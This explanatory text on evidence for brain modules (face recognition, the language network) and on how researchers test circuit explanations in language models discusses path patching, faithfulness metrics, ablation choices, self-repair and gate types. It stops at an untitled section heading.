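Researchers have most of the evidence about face recognition that they lack about cheater detection. They have patients with opposite deficits, a brain area they can find in nearly everyone, and ways of interfering with such areas in people whose brains otherwise work normally.

In 1997 Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann published 19 experiments on C.K., a man who could not recognise most objects after a head injury and had great difficulty reading. Yet he recognised upright faces as well as anyone. Shown a painting by Arcimboldo, who composed portraits out of fruit and vegetables, he saw the face but could not make out what it was made of. He was much worse than other people at recognising upside-down faces, perhaps because people recognise those partly in the way they recognise objects.

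The opposite condition is prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces. Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington described a man, W.J., who developed it after a series of strokes and then took up sheep farming. He could recognise his sheep by their faces but not the people he knew. Another patient, L.H., matched upside-down faces better than upright ones, whereas healthy people find upright faces easier. A shortage of a single resource cannot explain both C.K. and these patients, because C.K. would have had enough of it to recognise faces but too little to recognise objects.

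Also in 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun found that a small part of the fusiform gyrus, known as the fusiform face area, responded more strongly to faces than to objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. They then checked that it also responded more strongly to intact faces than to scrambled faces, houses and hands, to rule out that it was responding to simple visual features or to anything human.

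Later researchers tested whether recognising faces depends on such areas by interfering with the brain directly. The fusiform face area lies too deep for transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts the cortex through the skull, but another face-selective area lies nearer the surface at the back of the head. In 2009 David Pitcher and colleagues stimulated this area and two of its neighbours while healthy volunteers compared pictures. Stimulating the face area made people worse at telling apart faces, but not bodies or objects. Stimulating the second area impaired only judgements about bodies, and stimulating the third impaired only judgements about objects. Because each volunteer acts as their own control, researchers using this design don't have to guess what patients could do before an injury or account for years of recovery after it.

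Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through electrodes over one such patient's fusiform face areas. The face of the doctor in front of him seemed to turn into someone else's, while other things he looked at changed little. Five years later Gerwin Schalk and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in another patient, who then saw parts of a face on a ball and a box. These are only two patients, but the results are hard to explain if the sites contribute equally to perceiving every kind of object.

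### Three objections to a face module

Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr proposed that the fusiform face area specialises in distinguishing similar things of any kind that a person has learned to tell apart. Most people can tell thousands of faces apart but have no reason to tell one chair from another of the same type. Gauthier and her colleagues trained volunteers to recognise greebles, invented creatures that all have the same basic shape, and found that the area's response to them increased with training. They also found stronger responses to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers.

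Patients allow a test of whether expertise depends on the same machinery as face recognition. Edward, who had never been able to recognise faces, learned to tell greebles apart as quickly as other people. C.K., who had collected toy soldiers, could no longer tell them apart after his accident but still recognised faces normally. W.J. could not recognise faces after his strokes but learned to recognise his sheep. All three cases are difficult for the expertise theory to explain. Its defenders can answer that a few hours with greebles are not comparable to a lifetime of seeing faces, and can point to patients who lost both abilities, such as a birdwatcher who could no longer recognise birds or people. But a stroke can easily damage two neighbouring areas at once, so patients who lose both abilities are weaker evidence than patients who lose only one.

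The next objection comes from a different way of analysing brain scans. Kanwisher and her colleagues looked for the place that responds most strongly to faces, whereas James Haxby and colleagues (2001) looked at the whole pattern of strong and weak responses across the underside of the temporal lobes. Six people viewed pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs and other categories. From the response patterns, the researchers could identify with 96 per cent accuracy which of two categories a person had been viewing. Accuracy was still 94 per cent when they left out the places that responded most to the category in question. The pattern within the face area alone also carried information about other objects. They concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in overlapping patterns spread over a wide area, rather than in a separate area for each.

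A researcher may be able to read information from an area even if the brain does not use it there. Pitcher's results bear on this, because stimulating a face-selective area did not make people worse with objects. Scans are also coarse, since each point combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues recorded from single neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain and found that 97 per cent of those that responded to pictures strongly preferred faces. Haxby's findings still rule out the simplest picture, in which an area for faces carries no information about anything else, but they are consistent with an area whose contribution to behaviour is almost entirely to do with faces.

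In *Neural reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson raised an objection to modules in general. He argued that evolution and learning constantly put existing circuits to new uses, without necessarily removing the old ones. He reviewed nearly 1,500 scanning experiments on subjects from vision and action to language and mathematics, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in several of these domains. The domains differed mainly in which regions worked together. On this view, a region contributes some basic operation to many abilities, and damage can produce a double dissociation because two abilities rely on different combinations of regions, as in the example with a and b.

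### The language network

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, was one of Anderson's main examples of reuse. But its exact position varies from person to person, so if researchers average many people's scans, two small neighbouring areas with different functions can look like one area with both.

Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues therefore located the language areas in each person separately, by finding where the brain responds more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. They reported in 2011 that these areas, in the frontal and temporal lobes, responded little or not at all when the same people did arithmetic, held things in memory or listened to music. The following year they showed that Broca's area contains one part that responds to language next to another that responds to almost any demanding task. Averaging across people may therefore explain much of the apparent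 reuse in Broca's area. This criticism may not apply to every region Anderson examined, and a region that doesn't respond to the tasks tested might still respond to others.

Studies of patients with brain damage support a separation between language and other kinds of reasoning. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose aphasia, a loss of language, was so severe that they could not tell from a sentence who had done what to whom. They could still do sums in which the order of the numbers matters and work out expressions with brackets, even though arithmetic, like grammar, requires people to combine symbols according to their order. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found the complementary pattern in a larger group with injuries in various places. The more damage patients had to the areas that respond to demanding tasks, the more their general problem-solving suffered.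 Damage to the language areas did not predict this loss, but it did predict how badly patients did at producing words.

Fedorenko's group has found less division inside the language network. In scans from 2020, every area that responded to sentence structure also responded to word meanings. A network can evidently be specific to language without having a separate part for grammar, the ability linguists have most often proposed a module for. Some aphasic patients do have more trouble with grammar than with words, and others have more trouble with words, but given the results from Plaut's network, this is not enough to show that each ability has its own machinery.

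## How do researchers establish that a language model contains a circuit?

Researchers who study a language model can disable any part of it, restore it exactly, and repeat the experiment on as many prompts as they like, whereas Stone and her colleagues had one patient and 41 problems. This control makes it fairly easy to show that a part contributes to a task. It is harder to decide when a list of parts explains how the model performs the task, and researchers have proposed several sets of tests for this since 2022.

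### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

The founding example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

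The score ignores every word the model might produce other than the two names, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between them but not why it produces a name at all. On average, GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the model.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. To find the heads that might carry out these steps, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one connection at a time. They paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Then they ran the model on the original sentence and replaced one head's output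 with its output on the other version. The replacement affected only the direct route from that head to a chosen destination, because they held all the other heads at their original values. A large change in the logit difference meant that the head directly influenced that destination.

They began with the final logits as the destination and found three heads that strongly favoured the right name. Next they made those three heads the destination and looked for the heads that influenced them, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

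| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
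| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The researchers also tested what the heads do. When they simulated a name mover that read only a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) with those from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" by about the same margin as it had favoured "Mary". Reversing only the information about where the repeated name first occurred gave a difference of −0.99. The heads evidently signal the position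 of the repeated name more than its identity.

The copied activations changed the answer in the way the explanation predicts, so this is evidence about what the components compute as well as whether they contribute to the answer. The clock-time head that Quirke studied failed a similar test. Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to fool the model. When they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated "John". They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

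### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria for judging a circuit as a whole. They called the full model M and the circuit C, and defined F(C) as the average logit difference after ablating every head outside C. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the head's information about grammar but removes any about which name occurs twice.

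Faithfulness measures whether the circuit on its own performs like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same machinery, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one copy will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness is meant to catch this by requiring the circuit and the model to stay alike after the same damage. For every set of heads K within the circuit,

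|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small,

where C∖K is the circuit without K. If K is the copy that the researcher found, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still works.

Minimality checks that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in it such that

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The set K is there because a backup head may matter only once the heads it replaces are gone.

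Redundancy was a problem. Disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, which led the researchers to discover the backup heads. With those heads included, the circuit passed the completeness test for random sets K and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the original score.

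A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, was about as faithful as the 26-head circuit. When heads were removed at random, the smaller circuit was less complete, but the search for the worst sets of heads found similarly large gaps in both. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks running throughout. Disabling every block after the first layer made the task impossible, so the 26 heads are at best the part of the mechanism that moves names.

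### Reading an algorithm from the weights

A much stricter standard is possible in a small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They found that the network turns each number into angles, adds the angles, and reads off the answer. It uses five frequencies,

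wₖ = 2πk/113, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For inputs a and b, the first set of weights produces the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these using school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and similarly for the sine. The last set of weights then gives each possible answer c a logit close to a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. When c is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. For any other c they partly cancel out.

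The evidence came from both the network's weights and experiments. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, account for almost all of the matrix that converts the MLP neurons into logits, leaving an error of under 0.55 per cent of its size. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's logits with the researchers' formula also reduced the error on sums it had not seen in training.

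This was possible because the network does one task, the task has an exact mathematical definition, and there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check all of them. None of these conditions holds for a language model, which does many tasks with the same weights and has too many possible inputs to check.

Even in small networks, an algorithm is hard to recognise without the right mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on modular multiplication uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Earlier work had suggested that such networks use a mixture of all frequencies, because it analysed multiplication with a tool suited to addition. Nobody knows what the right tool would be for most of what a language model does. The logarithm result may also hold only for networks trained in a particular way. *Uncovering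 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same arithmetic.

Some researchers now look for mathematical proofs about circuits. The methods in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) can guarantee that a circuit stays faithful throughout a continuous range of inputs, which testing a sample of inputs cannot do. But according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), such methods still work only on small models, because proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers.

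### Comparison with random circuits

How faithful does a circuit have to be? Wang and colleagues set no threshold for 87 per cent to pass or fail. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between heads and MLP blocks. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

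- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. They allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

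Two of the circuits were synthetic. Engineers had compiled a program into a transformer, so its true circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. One identifies indirect objects, one continues a repeated sequence (induction), one completes a date range with a later year (greater-than), and one predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation (docstring).

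| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, reversing a sequence | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Synthetic, computing a proportion | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Only the indirect object and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

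The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every sentence would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant difference or dependence, respectively. The researchers did not measure how often either test misses a real one.

Two less strict tests compare the circuit with 100 circuits built from random paths between the model's input and output. A circuit passes the first test if it is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of these random circuits. All four discovered circuits easily beat random circuits of their own size, and the indirect object and greater-than circuits even beat random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections.

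A circuit passes the other test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any of the model's connections, the docstring circuit failed and the other three passed. But the damage depended on how the researchers disabled the connections. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt, removing the indirect object or greater-than circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. The researchers conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

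Comparing a circuit with random circuits of similar size can show that not just any set of parts that size would have done as well. This is a modest result, because a random circuit may fail only because it omits a single connection the task requires. Outperforming random circuits does not show that the researchers have correctly described what their circuit computes.

### Checking each step

A researcher who describes an algorithm is claiming that the model goes through certain intermediate steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore compare the algorithm with the network at every step. They need two translations: one turns the network's activations into the symbols the algorithm uses, and the other turns those symbols back into activations. Their four testable axioms then require the following, each with an error rate of at most ε:

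1. Prefix equivalence: running the algorithm from the start up to any step gives the same symbols as translating the network's activations at that point.
2. Component equivalence: each step gives the right result when it starts from the network's own state.
3. Prefix replaceability: putting the algorithm in place of the first part of the network, up to any step, leaves the final output unchanged.
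4. Component replaceability: so does putting a single step of the algorithm in place of the matching part of the network.

Write tᵢ for the i-th part of the network, hᵢ for the matching step of the algorithm, s for the network's state before that part, and αᵢ for the translation into symbols after step i. Component equivalence then requires

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(s)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(s))] ≥ 1 − ε.

The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is independently wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, at least one step will be wrong on about 40 per cent of inputs.

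Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that they had trained on a logic problem. Each input contained ten conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂", and the network had to say whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies them all. They concluded that the first layer reads the conditions, and that 34 neurons in the second layer each respond to formulas satisfied by particular assignments. They wrote two descriptions of these neurons, a simple one and a more complicated one:

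| | Simple description | Complicated description |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the final output when substituted for the network's own computation | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description predicts the neurons' activity much less accurately but preserves the final answer slightly better, so someone who tested only the final answer would have preferred the simple description.

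Palumbo and colleagues also retested the modular addition algorithm, for which Nanda and colleagues had given evidence resembling the second and fourth axioms but none for the other two. The algorithm satisfied all four, with no errors in the test data, but only if two internal states count as the same whenever they have the same effect on everything that follows. When Palumbo and colleagues instead compared the values in the middle step after rounding them to one decimal place, the algorithm failed completely on the two equivalence axioms. Even this well-understood network contains variation that the algorithm does not describe, although that variation does not affect the answer.

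### Scoring methods instead of circuits

By 2025 there were many automated methods for finding circuits, and researchers mostly tested each one in their own way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them on the same tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They define faithfulness as a proportion,

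f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is a logit difference, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. An f of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and an f of 1 means that it matches the network.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model, while others wanted every part that affects it, including parts that make its answer worse, like the negative name movers. The benchmark measures these separately. For each method, it builds circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections and plots f against size. The area under this curve measures how well the circuits perform. The area between the curve and the line f = 1, called the circuit-model distance, measures how much they differ from the model, so circuits that outperform the model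 are penalised.

The best methods did far better than random circuits. For indirect objects in Llama-3.1 8B, a model about 70 times the size of GPT-2 small, the lowest distance was 0.01, and on the harder set of school science questions it was 0.18. The distance for random circuits was 0.74 on both tasks. Most of the best methods use gradients to simultaneously estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them one at a time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods also worked well in a competition based on the benchmark.

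The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, so that researchers can check whether a method finds the right connections. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching of one connection at a time, which had the lowest distance on GPT-2 small (0.02), scored 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. The distance and the ranking score come from different networks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a circuit contains the connections the model uses just because it behaves like the model.

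### Populations of heads

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, for example, Gao and Gao (2026) gave language models a dozen labelled sentences, followed by a new sentence to label. The labels were made up, such as "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for complaints, so the models could not have memorised their meanings and had to infer them from the prompt. Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one.

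In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, about 20 "writer" heads store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads work against whichever label came last. Gao and Gao compared each group with random heads from the same layers and tested it on prompts they had not used to select it. Disabling 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, whereas disabling 20 random heads raised it by 0.02. Disabling 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

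To test faithfulness, they kept 79 heads and replaced the output of every other head, at the last position of the prompt, with that head's output on a different prompt with the same two labels. They report that the 79 heads preserve about 60 per cent of the margin. Their figures for this version of the test work out to 59 per cent for labels that are rare words and 49 per cent for labels such as "foo". A random set of about the same size preserved almost none of the margin.

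They then added 110 heads that they had found to matter when the labels are ordinary words such as "animal" and "food". The resulting 189 heads did better than the intact model, with a margin 0.89 nats above the model's 0.55 for labels such as "foo" and 1.26 above its 1.14 for rare words. Gao and Gao take this to show that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. It does show that the 189 heads are enough to produce the right answer. By Wang and colleagues' formula, however, the larger set is less faithful than the smaller one, because its margin is further from the model's own (by 0.89 nats rather than 0.28 for labels such as "foo"). The heads outside the larger set mostly reduce the margin, so an account that omits them explains how the model can label sentences but not why it isn't more confident.

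The result also depends on what replaces the missing heads. When Gao and Gao replaced them with their average outputs over ordinary text, the circuit kept none of the margin and did no better than random heads. They replaced heads only at the last position, so the test covers only how the model reads the stored information. Their evidence about how the model stores it comes from separate patching experiments.

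Gao and Gao did not find a minimal circuit. Disabling the most important reader by itself worsened performance by only 0.09 nats. Their explanation is that no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. They therefore describe populations of heads by the directions in which the heads read and write, and compare those directions with random ones. The limit on each head's contribution can't be the full explanation, because amplifying three readers fourfold did not make up for the loss of 17 others. It also doesn't show that the circuit fails Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which counts a head as necessary if removing it matters after other heads have been removed. Gao and Gao say they did not run that test.

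### Unstated assumptions

All these tests measure what happens when researchers intervene on a model. Concluding from the results that a certain circuit causes the behaviour requires assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching: that the circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour, that patching does not activate routes that are normally idle, and that the score measures the property of interest. If one of these is false, a circuit can score well and still be the wrong explanation.

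Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part. The only two that distinguished the score from the causal claim were papers about how such methods fail. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders also found no section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of those papers, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled, gave a score in place of an argument for the causal claim.

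The counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders in the second audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect a section on assumptions. They agreed only slightly better than chance about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu also unfairly accuse Wang and colleagues of ignoring parallel routes. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, devised the completeness test to detect such routes, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

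The main argument does not depend on the counts. A 13-head circuit and a 26-head circuit for the same task were about equally faithful, so faithfulness cannot be a reason to choose one over the other. Lin and Liu want authors to follow econometrics in stating whether a claim is causal, naming the strategy that supports it, listing the assumptions, testing at least one, and explaining what would change if the assumptions were false. They accept that such lists could become a formality, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that authors have tested in ways that could have proved them false.

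Researchers can also expose a claim to refutation by stating their predictions in advance. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then intervene on the mechanism, then check the claim under new conditions without adjusting anything. When Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet the thresholds set beforehand.

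## How can a circuit pass its tests and still be the wrong explanation?

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for identifying indirect objects recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. That figure depends partly on how they disabled the rest of the model. Even a perfect score would not prove the explanation correct, because the test itself can change how the model behaves, and several incompatible explanations can score equally well.

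### The choice of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested this circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with an average. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the signals on individual connections, the score rose substantially. In the version that best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100 per cent. The score fell when they used outputs from another prompt instead of averages, and also when they made replacements at every word instead of only at the words the hypothesis specifies. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

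A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a much higher score. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average while being too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

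The replacement value decides what information the ablation removes. Imagine a neuron that outputs 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every possible replacement value v on a single scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on two matched prompts, and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on the original one. If the original statement is true, m is 4 and Δ is −2, which gives:

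| Replacement | v | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Average over both kinds of statement | 4 | 0 |
| Value on the matched false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Replacing the neuron's value with the average removes the signal about truth, and replacing it with the value from the false statement reverses the signal. Replacing it with zero also reverses the signal, but at four times its normal strength. If the neuron's two values had been 1 and −1, zero would have been the average and would have removed the signal. Zero ablation can therefore have different effects on different neurons in the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions another option, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant harms the model least. It therefore gives the lowest estimate of a part's importance that any constant could give.

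None of these methods is right for every purpose. Replacing activations with zeros also deletes information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, while replacing them with averages preserves it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name, and averages to those who take that mechanism as given. Two researchers can find different circuits and both be right, as long as each states what their circuit is meant to explain.

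### Parts that compensate

In a hypothetical model, part A performs a task alone while part B is idle. If A fails, B takes over and restores performance to 90 per cent.

| Parts left working | Performance |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100% |
| A only | 100% |
| B only | 90% |
| Neither | 0% |

Removing A lowers performance by 10 points and removing B has no effect, so a researcher who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither matters much. But removing both lowers performance by 100 points. A faithfulness test could mislead the researcher even more. A circuit consisting only of B would score 90 per cent, slightly better than the circuit for indirect objects, even though B does nothing in the intact model.

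McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's answer, and how much that logit fell when they disabled the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because disabling a layer can also disrupt later ones, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, disabling the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two reactions together offset about 70 per cent of the loss.

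Compensation can also happen without any part taking over. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that disabling a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the head affects nothing else,

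change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Disabling the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, not by −0.5. A 2 per cent change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30 per cent of the compensation they found after disabling single heads on ordinary text. The total compensation varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded what the model had lost.

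Researchers disagree about what the compensating parts were doing beforehand. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant backups. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight known backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much each head matters before and after they remove the name movers, then rank the heads by the increase. In the example above, B's importance would rise from 0 to 90. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.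 The method therefore finds a part's backups only if the researcher has already identified that part.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is usually a part doing what it always does. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. As the researchers weakened the signal from those neurons in steps, the contributions of later parts changed along straight lines:

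E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much a later part supports the right verdict, and "own" and γ are constants for that part. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those, the slope was negative, so the part supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights. They think a counterweight opposes the right verdict in the intact model, and opposes it less when ablation weakens the signal. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects.

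A negative slope doesn't establish that a part is a counterweight. If own is 0 and γ is −0.5, the part contributes −0.5 in the intact model (λ = 1) and nothing once the signal is gone (λ = 0), as a counterweight should. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the part contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, as a dormant backup would. Only the contribution at λ = 1 distinguishes the two. Ahmad and colleagues measured it. The counterweights they describe in detail do oppose the verdict, but other parts they tested were inert in the intact model. They also chose the 81 parts for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

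The difference matters for any claim that a part is dedicated to a task. A backup is a second part of the model that can do the same job, but if there is only a counterweight, the first part is more important than the ablation indicated, and there may be no second mechanism.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three gates, each of which passes signals from several parts to a later one. With two inputs, the gates respond to the standard tests as follows:

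| Gate | The later part works if | Corrupt one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both inputs work | It fails | No effect |
| OR | either input works | No effect | It recovers |
| ADDER | each input adds its share | It weakens | It partly recovers |

The imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" contains an AND gate. Most automated methods for finding circuits corrupt one connection at a time, so they tend to miss some or all of the inputs to an OR gate. A circuit with only one of these inputs can still be faithful, and which one it includes may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order in which the method tests the connections.

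Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests. They label a connection AND if only corruption reveals it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those found by corruption alone, but removing them from the model did more damage, and repeated searches gave more consistent results. In the circuit for indirect objects, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, while the inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different roles. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable parts. However, the labels depend on how many connections the researcher keeps from each test. If one list is much longer than the other, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues keep the two lists the same length, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that every label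 is right.

The example of A and B is not quite an OR gate, because B is idle in the intact model. Corrupting B has no effect, and neither does restoring it, because its normal activation carries no signal. Both tests would miss a fully dormant backup, and a researcher would have to disable A first to find it.

### Patching part of a component

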